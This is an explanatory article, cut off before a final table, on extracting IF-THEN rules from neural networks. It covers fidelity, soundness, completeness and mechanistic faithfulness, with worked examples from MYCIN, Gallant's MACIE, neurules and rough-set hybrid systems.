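# Extracting inference rules from neural networks, and whether the rules explain what the network computes

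## What an extracted rule is and three ways it can be faithful

Rule extraction turns what a trained neural network has learned into statements of the form IF conditions THEN conclusion, which a person can read and check. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988. They found many papers from the 1990s, then a decline, and recently new interest. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as producing a description that is comprehensible and closely approximates the network's predictive behavior. This definition leaves open how close the approximation must be, and whether matching a network's outputs is enough to explain how the network produces them.

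### Units and layers

A neural network consists of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias:

net input = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias

The unit then applies an activation function to this sum to produce its output. The simplest activation function is a threshold, which outputs 1 if the sum is above zero (the unit "fires") and 0 otherwise. Networks that learn from data usually use a smooth function instead, such as the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net input)), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, so a unit can also be partly on.

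Units form layers. The input units hold the features of a case, such as a patient's temperature and blood values, and the output units hold the result. Hidden units lie between them and combine features into new ones. A network without hidden units can separate two classes only by a straight line, or by a flat surface when there are more than two features. Training sets the weights and biases. In backpropagation, the most common method, a program compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for a set of examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

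Training sets a network's weights without anyone needing to know what they mean. Craven listed several reasons why their meaning is hard to work out afterwards. Even in 1996, a typical network had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one feature on the output can depend on the values of other features. A hidden unit also often doesn't match any concept that a specialist in the field would recognize, because training tends to spread one meaningful feature over many units and to use each unit to help represent several features.

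### Rules and expert systems

An IF-THEN rule has one or more conditions, called antecedents, and a conclusion. Expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice, used rules of this kind. The standard example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections. One of its rules, paraphrased, is: IF the organism is gram-negative and it has the shape of a coccus, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*.

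*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a system into a knowledge base, which stores the rules and facts, and an inference engine, which applies them. Suppose the rules are IF A THEN B and IF B THEN C. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data, so given A it derives B and then C. In backward chaining, it starts from the goal. To find out about C, it looks for a rule that concludes C, which makes B the new goal, and then for a rule that concludes B, which makes A the next goal. If no rule concludes A, the program asks the user. MYCIN worked mainly backward, so its consultations consisted largely of questions.

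A physician using MYCIN could type WHY to find out the reason for a question. In one printed session, the question is whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital. In response to WHY, MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply and separates the conditions already established from the one still open. The command HOW displays the rules behind an earlier conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe this explanation facility in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. They remark that an explanation can consist simply of printing the rule, provided the rule adequately shows why the program acted. This works because the program runs on those same rules, so the physician reads a translation of what produced the conclusion.

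### Why people wanted rules from networks

Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems*, reported widespread agreement that the hardest and most expensive part of building an expert system was getting rules out of a human expert and debugging the result. For some problems there was no expert to ask. A neural network learns from examples instead of interviews, but it has no built-in way to explain its conclusions. Gallant proposed a connectionist expert system, which uses a trained network as its knowledge base. His system, MACIE, chained forward and backward over the network and justified its conclusions with IF-THEN rules. Gallant found it "amusing" that the knowledge base contained no such rules. MYCIN printed the rules it used to reason, whereas MACIE produced its rules by analyzing the network, and such an analysis can be wrong or leave things out.

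Explaining a network to its users was one motive for extracting rules. Craven also mentions validation, especially in fields such as medical diagnosis where people must be able to trust the system, and discovery, since a network may have learned a regularity that no one had noticed. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, adds that one may want to reuse what a network has learned in a different program, such as a planner. Craven's reason for extracting rules from a network instead of training a rule learner directly was that, on some problems, networks generalize better to new cases than the usual rule-learning and tree-learning programs do, and extraction tries to keep this advantage while making the result readable.

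By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need a classification. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) supplied the one that most later reviews follow. It compares methods by the form of their rules, the quality of the rules, the computation required, and how much the method depends on a particular kind of network or training. Reviewers have most often used another of its dimensions, translucency, which is the survey's term for how much a method uses the network's internals.

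Weight-based extraction, which the survey calls "decompositional", analyzes the hidden and output units one at a time. For each unit, it finds which combinations of incoming signals push the sum over the threshold and writes these as rules. It then joins the rules of all the units into a set that leads from inputs to outputs. Query-based extraction, or "pedagogical" extraction, ignores the network's internal units. It feeds the network chosen inputs, records the outputs, and learns rules from the pairs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces this idea to a 1994 paper by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik and the name to the 1995 survey. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced the best-known example, Trepan, which uses queries to grow a decision tree that approximates the network. Some methods, called "eclectic", combine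 the two approaches by inspecting the units but producing rules that mention only inputs and outputs.

Querying works on any model that maps inputs to outputs, neural or not, but the resulting rules cannot refer to anything that happens between input and output. Rules read from the weights can refer to hidden units, but they depend on assumptions about how those units behave.

### Two networks with the same rules

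A very small example network has three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and all its units have threshold activation.

Network A is a single unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, so it fires when a + b + c is at least 2.

Network B has two hidden units and an output unit:

- h1 fires when a and b are both on (weights 1 and 1, bias −1.5).
- h2 fires when c is on together with a or b or both (weights 1 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c, bias −2.5).
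- The output unit fires when h1 or h2 or both are on (weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5).

With three inputs there are only eight possible cases:

| a | b | c | Sum a + b + c | A's output | h1 | h2 | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
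| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output columns are identical. Both networks compute "at least two of three", and the same three rules describe both:

- IF a AND b THEN fire.
- IF a AND c THEN fire.
- IF b AND c THEN fire.

If none of the rules applies, the output is 0. Each rule is as general as it can be. For example, IF a AND b always holds for network A, because when both inputs are on, the sum is at least 2 whatever the value of c. Without b, the rule fails when only a is on. The three rules can be shortened to "2 of {a, b, c}", which Craven and others call an m-of-n rule. The reduction in rules is small here but grows quickly, since a single "5 of 10" rule replaces 252 plain rules.

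### Three senses of "faithful"

The weakest requirement for extracted rules is that they agree with the network on a sample of cases. The rules' fidelity is the share of sampled cases on which they give the same answer as the network. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of cases answered correctly. Suppose the right behavior in our example was to fire only when all three inputs are on. Both networks and the rules would then be wrong on the same three of the eight cases. The rules would have a fidelity of 100 percent and an accuracy of 62.5 percent, and their errors would not make them a worse description of the network.

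Fidelity depends on which cases are in the sample. Suppose we delete the rule IF b AND c and test the remaining two rules on data in which b and c are never on together without a. They agree with the network on every case in that data, even though they disagree with it on the case 0, 1, 1.

A stricter demand is agreement on every possible input, and it has two halves. Rules are sound if they never derive a conclusion that the network does not also give. They are complete if they derive every conclusion that the network does give. The two come apart easily. The pair IF a AND b and IF a AND c is sound but incomplete, because it misses 0, 1, 1. The pair IF a AND b and IF c is complete but unsound: it covers all four cases in which the networks fire, and it also fires on 0, 0, 1, where they do not. (The word "complete" has a looser use as well. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define completeness as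 the share of input examples that the rules cover, which a sample can estimate.)

The full set of three rules is both sound and complete for both networks. The table proves this by listing every case, but a short argument also proves it. Any two inputs that are on bring A's sum to 2, and A never fires with fewer than two inputs on. In B, a and b together switch on h1, c with either of the others switches on h2, and nothing else switches on either unit. Such arguments are needed when there are too many cases to list. Thirty on/off inputs allow more than a billion cases, and inputs that take any real value cannot be listed at all. Craven points out that a finite set of exact rules must exist whenever the inputs and output classes are discrete, because the number of possible cases is finite, but that set may be too long to read.

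Soundness and completeness still concern only the network's inputs and outputs. Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997), in *The truth is in there*, distinguish two things that a trained network cannot provide in human terms: an explanation of all the knowledge it contains, and an explanation of how it reaches a particular result. A sound and complete set of rules covers every answer the network can give, but it need not describe how the network reaches those answers. Describing that process requires mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the intermediate steps of the description correspond to steps the network carries out.

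One description with such a step sets m to true when a AND b, then fires if m is true or if c is on together with a or b. It gives the right output for both networks on all eight cases. The step has a counterpart in B, where h1 is on exactly when m is true, but not in A. Before its output, A computes only the sum, which is 2 both for 1, 1, 0, where m is true, and for 1, 0, 1, where m is false, so m can't be recovered from it. The description "count the inputs that are on, and fire if the count is at least 2" fits A but not B. Both of B's hidden units are off for 0, 0, 0 and for 0, 0, 1, so the output unit receives the same signals whether the count is 0 or 1.

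The three plain rules have the same problem. A reader could take them to mean that the network has three detectors, one for each pair of inputs. Network B has a unit for the pair a and b, but none for a and c alone, because h2 also responds to the pair b and c. Network A has no detectors for pairs.

Since A and B agree on every input, no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them, but changing their internals can. If h1 is held at 0, network B gets the input 1, 1, 0 wrong and the other seven right. Setting a single weight or bias in A to zero never causes that error alone. For example, removing the weight on a also makes A get 1, 0, 1 wrong. Someone who knows only the three rules cannot predict either failure. Finding a unit that matches a step is not enough either, because the rest of the network might not use that unit. Researchers therefore use interchange interventions, in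 which they replace an internal value with the one it takes on another input and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

Weight-based extraction starts from the units themselves, which would make its rules mechanistically faithful for networks A and B. Craven gives two reasons to doubt that the same holds for trained networks. First, methods that write a separate rule for each hidden unit treat the unit as either on or off, but real hidden units often take graded values. Second, training often spreads a small number of derived features over a larger number of units, so a rule for any single unit corresponds poorly to what the network has learned.

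## Expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base

Craven's two doubts about rules for single hidden units apply less to MACIE, the connectionist expert system that Gallant developed in the mid-1980s. Each of its units is true, false or unknown, never partly on. In the example Gallant used to explain the system, every unit between the inputs and the conclusions also represents something with a name, such as a disease. If rules taken from weights can explain any network, they should be able to explain this one.

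MACIE stands for Matrix Controlled Inference Engine. Alpaslan and Tolun (1994), in *connectionist expert system*, quote Gallant's 1988 summary, which describes two programs. One builds a network from training examples, and the other draws conclusions from any network built this way. Gallant tried them on many artificial problems and on several medical and economic ones.

### The learning matrix

MACIE's whole knowledge base is a table of integers, called the learning matrix, that represents a neural network. *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, Gallant's patent filed in 1985, illustrates it with invented diseases and drugs. The inputs are six facts about a patient, including a red rash and an allergy to the drug cacamycin. Two intermediate variables stand for the diseases inflamed plethorus and poblanocosis, and two goal variables stand for the decisions to give cacamycin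 or merdecillin. Each disease and each drug has its own row, which holds a bias and a weight for every variable. Facts are entered as +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown. Each row acts as a threshold unit, making its variable true if the weighted sum is above zero and false if it is below zero.

A person can list the variables that each row may depend on. Poblanocosis, for example, depends only on white cell count, tough skin and red rash, so all its other weights are zero. The learning program trains each row separately, so the training examples must give values for the diseases as well as the drugs, which is why the intermediate units have names.

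Gallant found the weights with the pocket algorithm, a modification of perceptron learning. Perceptron learning picks a training example at random and computes the row's sum. If the sign is right, the weights stay the same. If the sum should have been positive, the program adds the example's input values to the weights, and if it should have been negative, the program subtracts them. When some set of weights fits every example, these corrections eventually produce such a set. When the examples are noisy or contradict each other, there may be no such set, in which case the corrections never stop and the last weights may be poor. The pocket algorithm therefore keeps a second copy of the row and overwrites it only when the working row gets a longer run of correct answers than the stored row did. At the end, it returns the stored copy.

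### Conclusions from partial information

A doctor rarely has every test result at the start of a consultation. MACIE handles this by calculating how much the missing facts could still change. For each row it computes two numbers:

K = bias + the sum of (weight × value) over the known variables

U = the sum of the absolute weights of the unknown variables

An unknown variable will turn out to be +1 or −1, so it can change the row's sum by at most the absolute value of its weight. If |K| is greater than U, the missing facts cannot change the sign, and MACIE can fix the value of the row's variable. In this arithmetic form of forward chaining, MACIE goes through the matrix repeatedly, because knowing a disease may be enough to decide on a drug, and stops when a pass produces nothing new.

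For a row that is still open, MACIE estimates a likelihood between −1 and +1. It multiplies each weight by the likelihood of its variable, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the row's absolute weights. To choose the next question, it takes the open goal whose likelihood is farthest from zero and finds the unknown variable with the largest absolute weight in that goal's row. If it is an input, MACIE asks the user for it. If it is a disease, MACIE searches that disease's row in the same way, which is backward chaining. Gallant also suggests considering the cost of each test. When no useful question remains, MACIE gives the user the likelihoods as a best guess.

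Any value the bound fixes matches the full network's value, but the bound can miss a conclusion that is already certain. Suppose one hidden unit is true exactly when x is true, and another exactly when x is false. An output unit receives each with a weight of 1 and has a bias of 1. The two hidden values always cancel, so the output is always true. But while x is unknown, both hidden units are unknown, so K is 1 and U is 2, and MACIE leaves the output undetermined.

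### Three goals and three inputs

In an example from Gallant's 1987 paper, the goals in a small matrix form a choice group, so only the goal with the largest sum can be true. The user has initially told MACIE that V2 is true, and V1 and V3 are unknown.

| Goal | Bias | V1 | V2 | V3 | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

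In a choice group, the bound applies to the gap between two goals. G3 leads G2 by 7, and the unknown inputs can change that gap by at most |2 − 3| + |(−5) − (−4)| = 2, so G2 is false. G3 leads G1 by only 3, and the unknown inputs could change that gap by 1 + 9 = 10. V3 accounts for 9, so MACIE asks for V3. If V3 is true, the three sums become 6, −8 and 0. V1 can change the gap between G1 and G3 by only 1, so MACIE concludes G1 without asking for V1. If V3 is false, MACIE concludes G3.

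### Building the justification

To justify a conclusion, MACIE has to construct a rule from the weights, since, in Gallant's words, "there are no such rules in the knowledge base." A simple way would be to list everything the user had told it:

IF V2 AND V3 THEN G1.

This rule is sound but longer than necessary. If V3 is true and the other two inputs are unknown, the sums for G1, G2 and G3 are 4, −7 and −3. G1 leads G3 by 7, and V1 and V2 together can change that gap by at most 2. G1 leads G2 by 11, and they can change that gap by at most 3. V3 alone is therefore enough, so the shorter rule IF V3 THEN G1 is sound. A true V2 adds 2 to G1 and 3 to G3, which has the next-highest sum in this case, so it narrows G1's lead. Including V2 in the rule could mislead a reader into thinking that it favoured G1.

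If V3 is false, the answer is G3 when V2 is true and G2 when V2 is false. V1 never changes the answer. Three rules therefore describe the whole matrix (IF V3 THEN G1, IF V2 AND NOT V3 THEN G3, and IF NOT V2 AND NOT V3 THEN G2), but one consultation yields at most one of them.

For a single threshold unit, the bound gives a simple procedure for building a short rule. The procedure uses the known conditions that pushed the sum toward the conclusion. For a true conclusion, these are the true inputs with positive weights and the false inputs with negative weights. The procedure adds them to the rule one at a time, in decreasing order of absolute weight, and treats every variable outside the rule as unknown. It stops as soon as K has the right sign and |K| exceeds U. No sound rule that fits the case has fewer conditions. If a condition is an intermediate variable, such as a disease, the same procedure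 gives a further rule for that variable.

Gallant's patent uses the same test to check rules that a user enters alongside the training examples. The learning program treats the variables a rule leaves out as unknown, and it corrects the weights if |K| does not exceed U. Researchers in formal verification now look for sufficient conditions of this kind in networks with many layers. The test does not help when MACIE can only estimate the answer from likelihoods, because the known facts then don't guarantee it.

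### Diagnosing a lemonade plant

In the 1987 paper, Gallant tested the learning method on an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. A fuel cell turns the gases into water and electricity, and the electricity powers a lemon squeezer and a refrigeration unit. The factory has eight gauges, each wrong between 5 and 25 percent of the time. There are nine possible diagnoses: eight faults and "all systems operating correctly." At each training step, the program picked a noise-free example and reversed each gauge reading with that gauge's probability of error. Training took 10,000 steps and about a minute.

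Gallant tested the noise-trained network on batches of 1,000 new noisy cases, and it got about 810 right per batch. A network trained without noise got about 750 right, although it was correct on every noise-free example, compared with only 90 percent for the noise-trained network. Always guessing the most common answer would get 513 right, and guessing at random would get 111.

These scores measure diagnostic accuracy and do not test the justifications. Gallant did not report how long the printed rules were or whether a plant operator could use them. About 190 of the 1,000 diagnoses were wrong, and a justification can follow soundly from the network's weights whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

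Gallant observed that the network diagnoses a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges look normal, as long as the other gauges fit the pattern. A broken fuel cell produces exactly these readings when there is no noise. The network probably diagnoses a hydrogen fault instead because Gallant considered that fault ten times as important to detect, and so put ten times as many examples of it in the training set. A rule listing the gauge readings could be sound without showing the effect of these extra examples.

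### Systems that keep symbolic rules

THEO, an expert system with about 700 handwritten rules, forecast solar flares as well as a skilled human did. In 1988, Bradshaw, Fozzard and Ceci trained a network, TheoNet, on THEO's database, as described in *A Connectionist Expert System that Actually Works*. TheoNet received the same ten categories of solar data as THEO, coded as 17 inputs, and produced a score for each of three classes of flare. The researchers measured how well the scores separated days with flares from days without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TheoNet reached 0.71, 0.78 and 0.90 for the three classes, against 0.68, 0.70 and 0.78 for THEO. The 0.90 is based on only four flares.

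TheoNet took less than a week to develop, whereas THEO had taken more than a year. This comparison somewhat favors TheoNet, because THEO's developers had already found out which data mattered. TheoNet makes its forecasts without any symbolic part, so THEO's rules can explain only THEO's forecasts. This is true even though the two systems scored similarly, because systems with similar scores can miss different flares. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledged that their network could not easily provide the explanations that a rule base does. They wanted to find out whether its hidden units were related to THEO's rules, but had not yet done so.

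Expert networks avoid this gap by starting from finished rules. Lacher (2007), in *Processes for Automated and Machine Assisted Knowledge Discovery*, describes how to translate a rule base of the MYCIN type into a network. Every concept becomes a node, and so does every AND or NOT. The connection from a rule's conditions to its conclusion has the rule's certainty factor as its weight. A concept node does not simply add up its inputs. It combines evidence by the same formula as the expert system, which for supporting evidence is

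1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₙ)

Two rules that support a conclusion with strengths 0.8 and 0.5 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Because the network uses the same formulas as the original expert system, it gives the same output for every input. A form of backpropagation then adjusts the certainty factors to fit cases with known answers.

In this design, people write the rules and the network tunes their strengths, called certainty factors. Each rule has its own place in the network and each intermediate conclusion has its own node, so the rules, printed with their new certainty factors, are mechanistically faithful by construction. They may not be sensible, because training fits the final answers and doesn't keep certainty factors near values that an expert would accept. RAPTURE, a related system described in *Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor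 Rule Bases* (Mahoney and Mooney, 1993), also adds new rules, choosing conditions by how well they separate the training cases. In some recent systems, a language model writes the rules and a separate symbolic program reasons with them.

Neurules are closer to MACIE, but each rule is a single threshold unit trained independently of the others. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas (2001), in *Constructing Modular Hybrid Rule Bases for Expert Systems*, objected that adding knowledge to a connectionist expert system means changing a large part of the network. A neurule is written like an ordinary IF-THEN rule, with a weight after each condition and a bias in front.

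A single unit cannot learn some patterns, such as "exactly one of two conditions is true." When training fails, the program picks the two positive examples that have the least in common and divides the remaining positive examples between them by similarity. It then trains a separate copy of the neurule on each group together with all the negative examples, and splits a group again if training on it fails. The conclusion holds if any copy fires. A neurule base therefore has several rules with the same conclusion where another network would need hidden units.

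Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas (2001), in *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, applied neurules to a data set of Gallant's about imaginary diseases. Three of the resulting sums are:

- Supercilliosis (a disease): −0.4 + 3.6 × hair loss + 3.6 × swollen feet − 0.8 × red ears
- Biramibio (a drug): −4.0 − 3.6 × hair loss + 3.6 × Namastosis (another disease) + 2.8 × Supercilliosis
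- Placibin (a drug): −2.2 − 5.4 × Placibin allergy + 4.6 × Supercilliosis + 1.8 × Namastosis

The patient in the example has hair loss. That alone rules out Biramibio, since K is −7.6 and U is 6.4. The program then asks about swollen feet and red ears. The patient has neither, so the sum for Supercilliosis is −0.4 + 3.6 − 3.6 + 0.8 = 0.4, and the program concludes that the patient has it. After learning that the patient is not allergic to Placibin, it recommends Placibin without asking about the symptoms of Namastosis.

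The program explains the diagnosis with the rule IF hair loss AND NOT red ears THEN Supercilliosis. It includes only conditions that supported the conclusion and were needed to reach it. The absence of swollen feet counted against the diagnosis, so the rule omits it. The rule is still sound because K is −0.4 + 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.0, and swollen feet can change the sum by only 3.6. The same check shows a mistake in the paper's rule for Placibin, which is printed as IF Placibin allergy AND Supercilliosis THEN Placibin, although the patient has no allergy. With the allergy, K is −3.0 and U is 1.8, so the neurule would never recommend the drug. The condition should be NOT Placibin allergy.

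In a neurule system, the units determine whether the known facts are enough to reach a conclusion. The symbolic part matches facts to conditions, chooses which neurule to pursue, and passes conclusions from one neurule to the next. The explanation describes the units' decisions and how they are linked, but not why the program asked its questions in the order it did.

Over 56 cases from this data set, the neurule program asked 202 questions and MACIE asked 231. On a data set about fitting contact lenses, the neurule program asked 79 and MACIE asked 101. The neurule program examined fewer conditions than MACIE on the disease data (586 against 986) but more on the lens data (602 against 443). Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas also argue that the neurule program's explanations are easier to follow because they contain fewer rules, but they did not test this on users. They returned to the comparison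 twenty years later, in *Neurules and connectionist expert systems* (2021). An unrelated method by Xu, Walter and Vreeken, also called NeuRules, trains a list of rules directly and predicts with the highest-priority rule that applies, so there is no separate network for the rules to describe.

### One case and the whole network

With the misprint corrected, the explanations for the patient with hair loss combine into one rule about symptoms: IF hair loss AND NOT red ears AND NOT Placibin allergy THEN Placibin. The rule is sound, but it covers only eight of the 64 possible combinations of the six symptoms in the data set, and the neurules recommend Placibin in 25. A user who has seen only this explanation cannot tell that the other 17 exist. With these weights, the system recommends Placibin for every patient who has at least one of the two diseases and no Placibin allergy. That rule is also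 short, but the explanation did not include it because Supercilliosis was enough for this patient. Collecting explanations from more patients would gradually cover more of the combinations, but would not show when all of them had been covered.

A user can follow this chain from symptoms to disease to drug because the diseases have names, whereas hidden units often have none. Some of MACIE's successors add rough sets. Hayashi built another successor, described in *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules*, with fuzzy rules for diagnosing four liver and gallbladder disorders. Its hidden units have fixed random weights between −10 and +10, and the pocket algorithm adjusts only the connections into the output units. On 163 new patients, the network was right 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent for a standard statistical method.

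A hidden unit with random weights does not correspond to any medical concept, so a doctor would learn nothing from a rule such as IF hidden unit 7 THEN cirrhosis. Hayashi's program carries MACIE's bounds through the hidden units and prints rules whose conditions use only the patient's sex and laboratory tests. It extracted 48 rules, 36 of them for excluding a disease. A rule obtained this way can guarantee the network's answer whatever the results of the remaining tests. But the network computes that answer through random combinations of the inputs, which the rule does not include. Different combinations could yield the same rule, as with networks A and B.

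## Rough sets combined with neural networks

MACIE and Hayashi's program obtain their rules from a network's weights. Rough set theory, which the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982, is a way to obtain rules from a table of cases without a network. Researchers have combined the two since the 1990s, sometimes by extending MACIE. Rules from a table describe the cases in it. Whether they also describe a network depends on which inputs the network receives and whose answers the table contains.

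### Certain and possible rules

A decision table has one row for each case. Its columns are condition attributes, such as symptoms, and a decision attribute, such as a diagnosis. Yahia and Mahmod (1999), in *Hybrid Expert System of Rough Set and Neural Network*, use eight patient records from a doctor:

| Patient | History | Temperature | Fever level | Pain | Weight loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
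| 1 | exists | 40 | high | yes | low | ill |
| 2 | exists | 37 | normal | yes | high | healthy |
| 3 | none | 36 | normal | yes | medium | healthy |
| 4 | relative | 42 | very high | yes | high | ill |
| 5 | relative | 39 | high | yes | high | healthy |
| 6 | relative | 41 | very high | yes | low | ill |
| 7 | exists | 42 | very high | no | medium | ill |
| 8 | none | 37 | normal | no | low | healthy |

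Yahia and Mahmod split history into three yes/no attributes (exists, none and relative). "Relative" presumably means that a relative has had the disease. Fever level, pain and weight loss bring the total to six condition attributes.

Two cases are indiscernible by a set of attributes if they have the same value for every attribute in the set. Indiscernible cases form a block. By fever level alone, the patients form three blocks: 2, 3 and 8 (normal); 1 and 5 (high); and 4, 6 and 7 (very high).

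The lower approximation of a group of cases consists of every block that lies entirely inside the group. The upper approximation consists of every block that contains at least one member of the group. For example, the ill patients are 1, 4, 6 and 7. With fever as the only attribute, the lower approximation of this group is patients 4, 6 and 7. The upper approximation also includes patients 1 and 5, because they have the same fever level but only patient 1 is ill.

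Blocks in the lower approximation give certain rules, such as IF fever is very high THEN ill. A block that is only in the upper approximation gives possible rules, such as IF fever is high THEN possibly ill and IF fever is high THEN possibly healthy. "Certain" means only that the table contains no exception, so a ninth patient could refute a certain rule.

The quality of classification measures how much of the table the certain rules cover:

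quality = (number of cases in the lower approximations of all decisions) / (number of all cases)

For fever alone, the lower approximations contain three ill and three healthy patients, so the quality is 6/8, or 0.75.

### Finding a reduct

A reduct is a minimal set of attributes with the same quality as all the attributes together. The core consists of the attributes that belong to every reduct. Finding all reducts is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large table, so Yahia and Mahmod's algorithm builds a single reduct step by step:

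1. Compute the quality for all six attributes. It is 1, since no two patients with different diagnoses look the same.
2. Find the core. Patients 4 and 5 have different diagnoses and differ only in fever, so every reduct must include fever. No other attribute is indispensable.
3. Compute how much each remaining attribute would add to the core's quality of 0.75. "History: exists," "history: relative" and weight loss would each add 0.25. "History: none" and pain would add nothing.
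4. Add the attribute with the largest gain. If several tie, choose the one that forms the fewest combinations of values with the attributes already in the set. "Relative" forms five combinations with fever, "exists" forms six and weight loss forms eight, so the algorithm adds "relative."
5. Stop if the quality now equals that of the full table, and otherwise repeat from step 3.

After a tie, the algorithm also drops the losing attributes from the search. This is harmless here, but in some tables it would discard an attribute required for the reduct.

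Yahia and Mahmod stop at the reduct, which is fever and "history: relative." It yields four certain rules:

- IF fever is normal THEN healthy.
- IF fever is very high THEN ill.
- IF fever is high AND history is relative THEN healthy.
- IF fever is high AND history is not relative THEN ill.

The rules for normal and very high fever rest on three patients each. Each rule for high fever rests on one.

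### Several rule sets for one table

Patients 1 and 5 are the only ones with the same fever level but different diagnoses. Any attribute that separates them completes a reduct, so fever could equally well have been paired with "exists" or with weight loss. With "exists," the last two rules become IF fever is high AND history exists THEN ill, and IF fever is high AND history does not exist THEN healthy. Both rule sets classify all eight patients correctly, but they give opposite diagnoses for a new patient with a high fever and no history.

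The second attribute is necessary only because of how Yahia and Mahmod divided the temperatures. All four ill patients have a temperature of at least 40, and all four healthy patients have at most 39. With a cut between 39 and 40, temperature alone would classify every patient correctly.

A network trained on all the attributes could use any of these regularities. Suppose it receives fever as −1, 0 or 1 (for normal, high or very high), weight loss as −1, 0 or 1 (for low, medium or high), and "relative" as 0 or 1. Here are two threshold units that diagnose illness when the sum is above zero:

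- Unit P: 2 × fever − relative + 0.5
- Unit Q: 2 × fever − weight loss + 0.5

Both units classify all eight patients correctly, so the four rules match both units on the whole table. But P does not use weight loss, and Q does not use history. Of the 54 possible combinations of history, fever level, pain and weight loss, the table contains eight, and the two units give different outputs for another eight. Someone who used the reduct to explain unit Q would name history, which has no effect on Q's output.

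### Where the rules come from

Yahia and Mahmod avoid this mismatch by finding the reduct before training. Their system adds a rough-set stage in front of MACIE to remove attributes and recode the remaining ones. In the patient example, the network receives only "relative" (0 or 1) and fever (−0.5, 0 or +0.5), so it can't use weight loss.

Pruning also makes the rules much easier to check, because it leaves only six possible inputs, and the eight patients cover five of them. The missing input is a patient with normal fever whose history is "relative." If a single threshold unit classifies all eight patients correctly, we can deduce its answer for the missing input. Among patients with this history, raising fever from high to very high changes the answer from healthy to ill, so fever must have a positive weight. Lowering fever from high to normal therefore keeps the answer at healthy, which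 matches the rules. The four rules are thus sound and complete for any such unit. A network with hidden units might answer differently for the missing input, but a single query would show whether it does.

The drawback is that data from eight patients determined what the network could learn. If weight loss were the real cause of the difference between patients 1 and 5, the network could not learn this from more training cases, because weight loss is not one of its inputs. Yahia and Mahmod did not test a trained network, so they had no evidence on whether pruning helped or harmed its diagnoses.

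In *Rough neural expert systems*, Yahia, Mahmod and colleagues (2000) kept this stage and also used rough sets in the inference engine. They applied the system to hepatitis and reported that it improved the inference procedures. As with THEO and TheoNet, rules that work beside a network explain the conclusions the system draws with them, but not necessarily the network's own conclusions.

*Mining classification rules using rough sets and neural networks* (Li and Wang, 2004) reverses the order. A neural network first removes attributes and noise from the table, and rough sets then produce rules from what is left. Li and Wang present this as a way to avoid the difficulty of extracting rules from a trained network. The system classifies with the finished rules, so they are the actual basis of its answers, like the rules in MYCIN. The network affects the rules only through its changes to the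 table, and the rules don't show why it made those changes.

### Rules as starting weights

Rough-set rules can also determine how a network is built. In *Rough fuzzy MLP*, Banerjee, Mitra and Pal (1998) extracted rules from the data, used the form of the rules to decide the number of hidden units, set the initial weights from the rules, and then trained the network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network with hidden layers. This one is "fuzzy" because it receives three numbers between 0 and 1 for each feature, which express how far the feature's value counts as low, medium and high.

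Pal, Mitra and Mitra describe the encoding in detail in *Rough-Fuzzy MLP* (2003). One of their example rules assigns a case to class 1 if feature 1 is low AND feature 2 is medium, OR if feature 2 is high AND feature 1 is medium. Each AND group gets its own hidden unit, which receives only the inputs in that group. The rule has two groups, so each hidden unit's connection to the output starts with a weight of 1/2. Each group has two conditions, so each input connection starts at half of that, or 1/4. The program adds a small random number to every weight.

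The initial weights show which conditions are grouped together in a rule, but not whether they are joined by AND or by OR, because the formula for the weights is the same in both cases. Training then changes the weights, so the original rules may no longer fit the network.

The 2003 version trains the network with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate networks and favors the better ones. It first develops a separate small network for each rule and then joins them. After that, it alters connections within each small network at a tenth of the rate for connections between the small networks, which helps preserve the original structure. Each candidate's score depends mostly on accuracy, with a small bonus for fewer connections.

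Pal and colleagues tested this network on three data sets, using 10 percent of the cases for training and the rest for testing. On the vowel sounds, it was already 64 percent accurate at the start of this training, compared with 44 percent for a similar network without rough-set rules. They then extracted new rules from the trained weights and measured their fidelity on the test cases:

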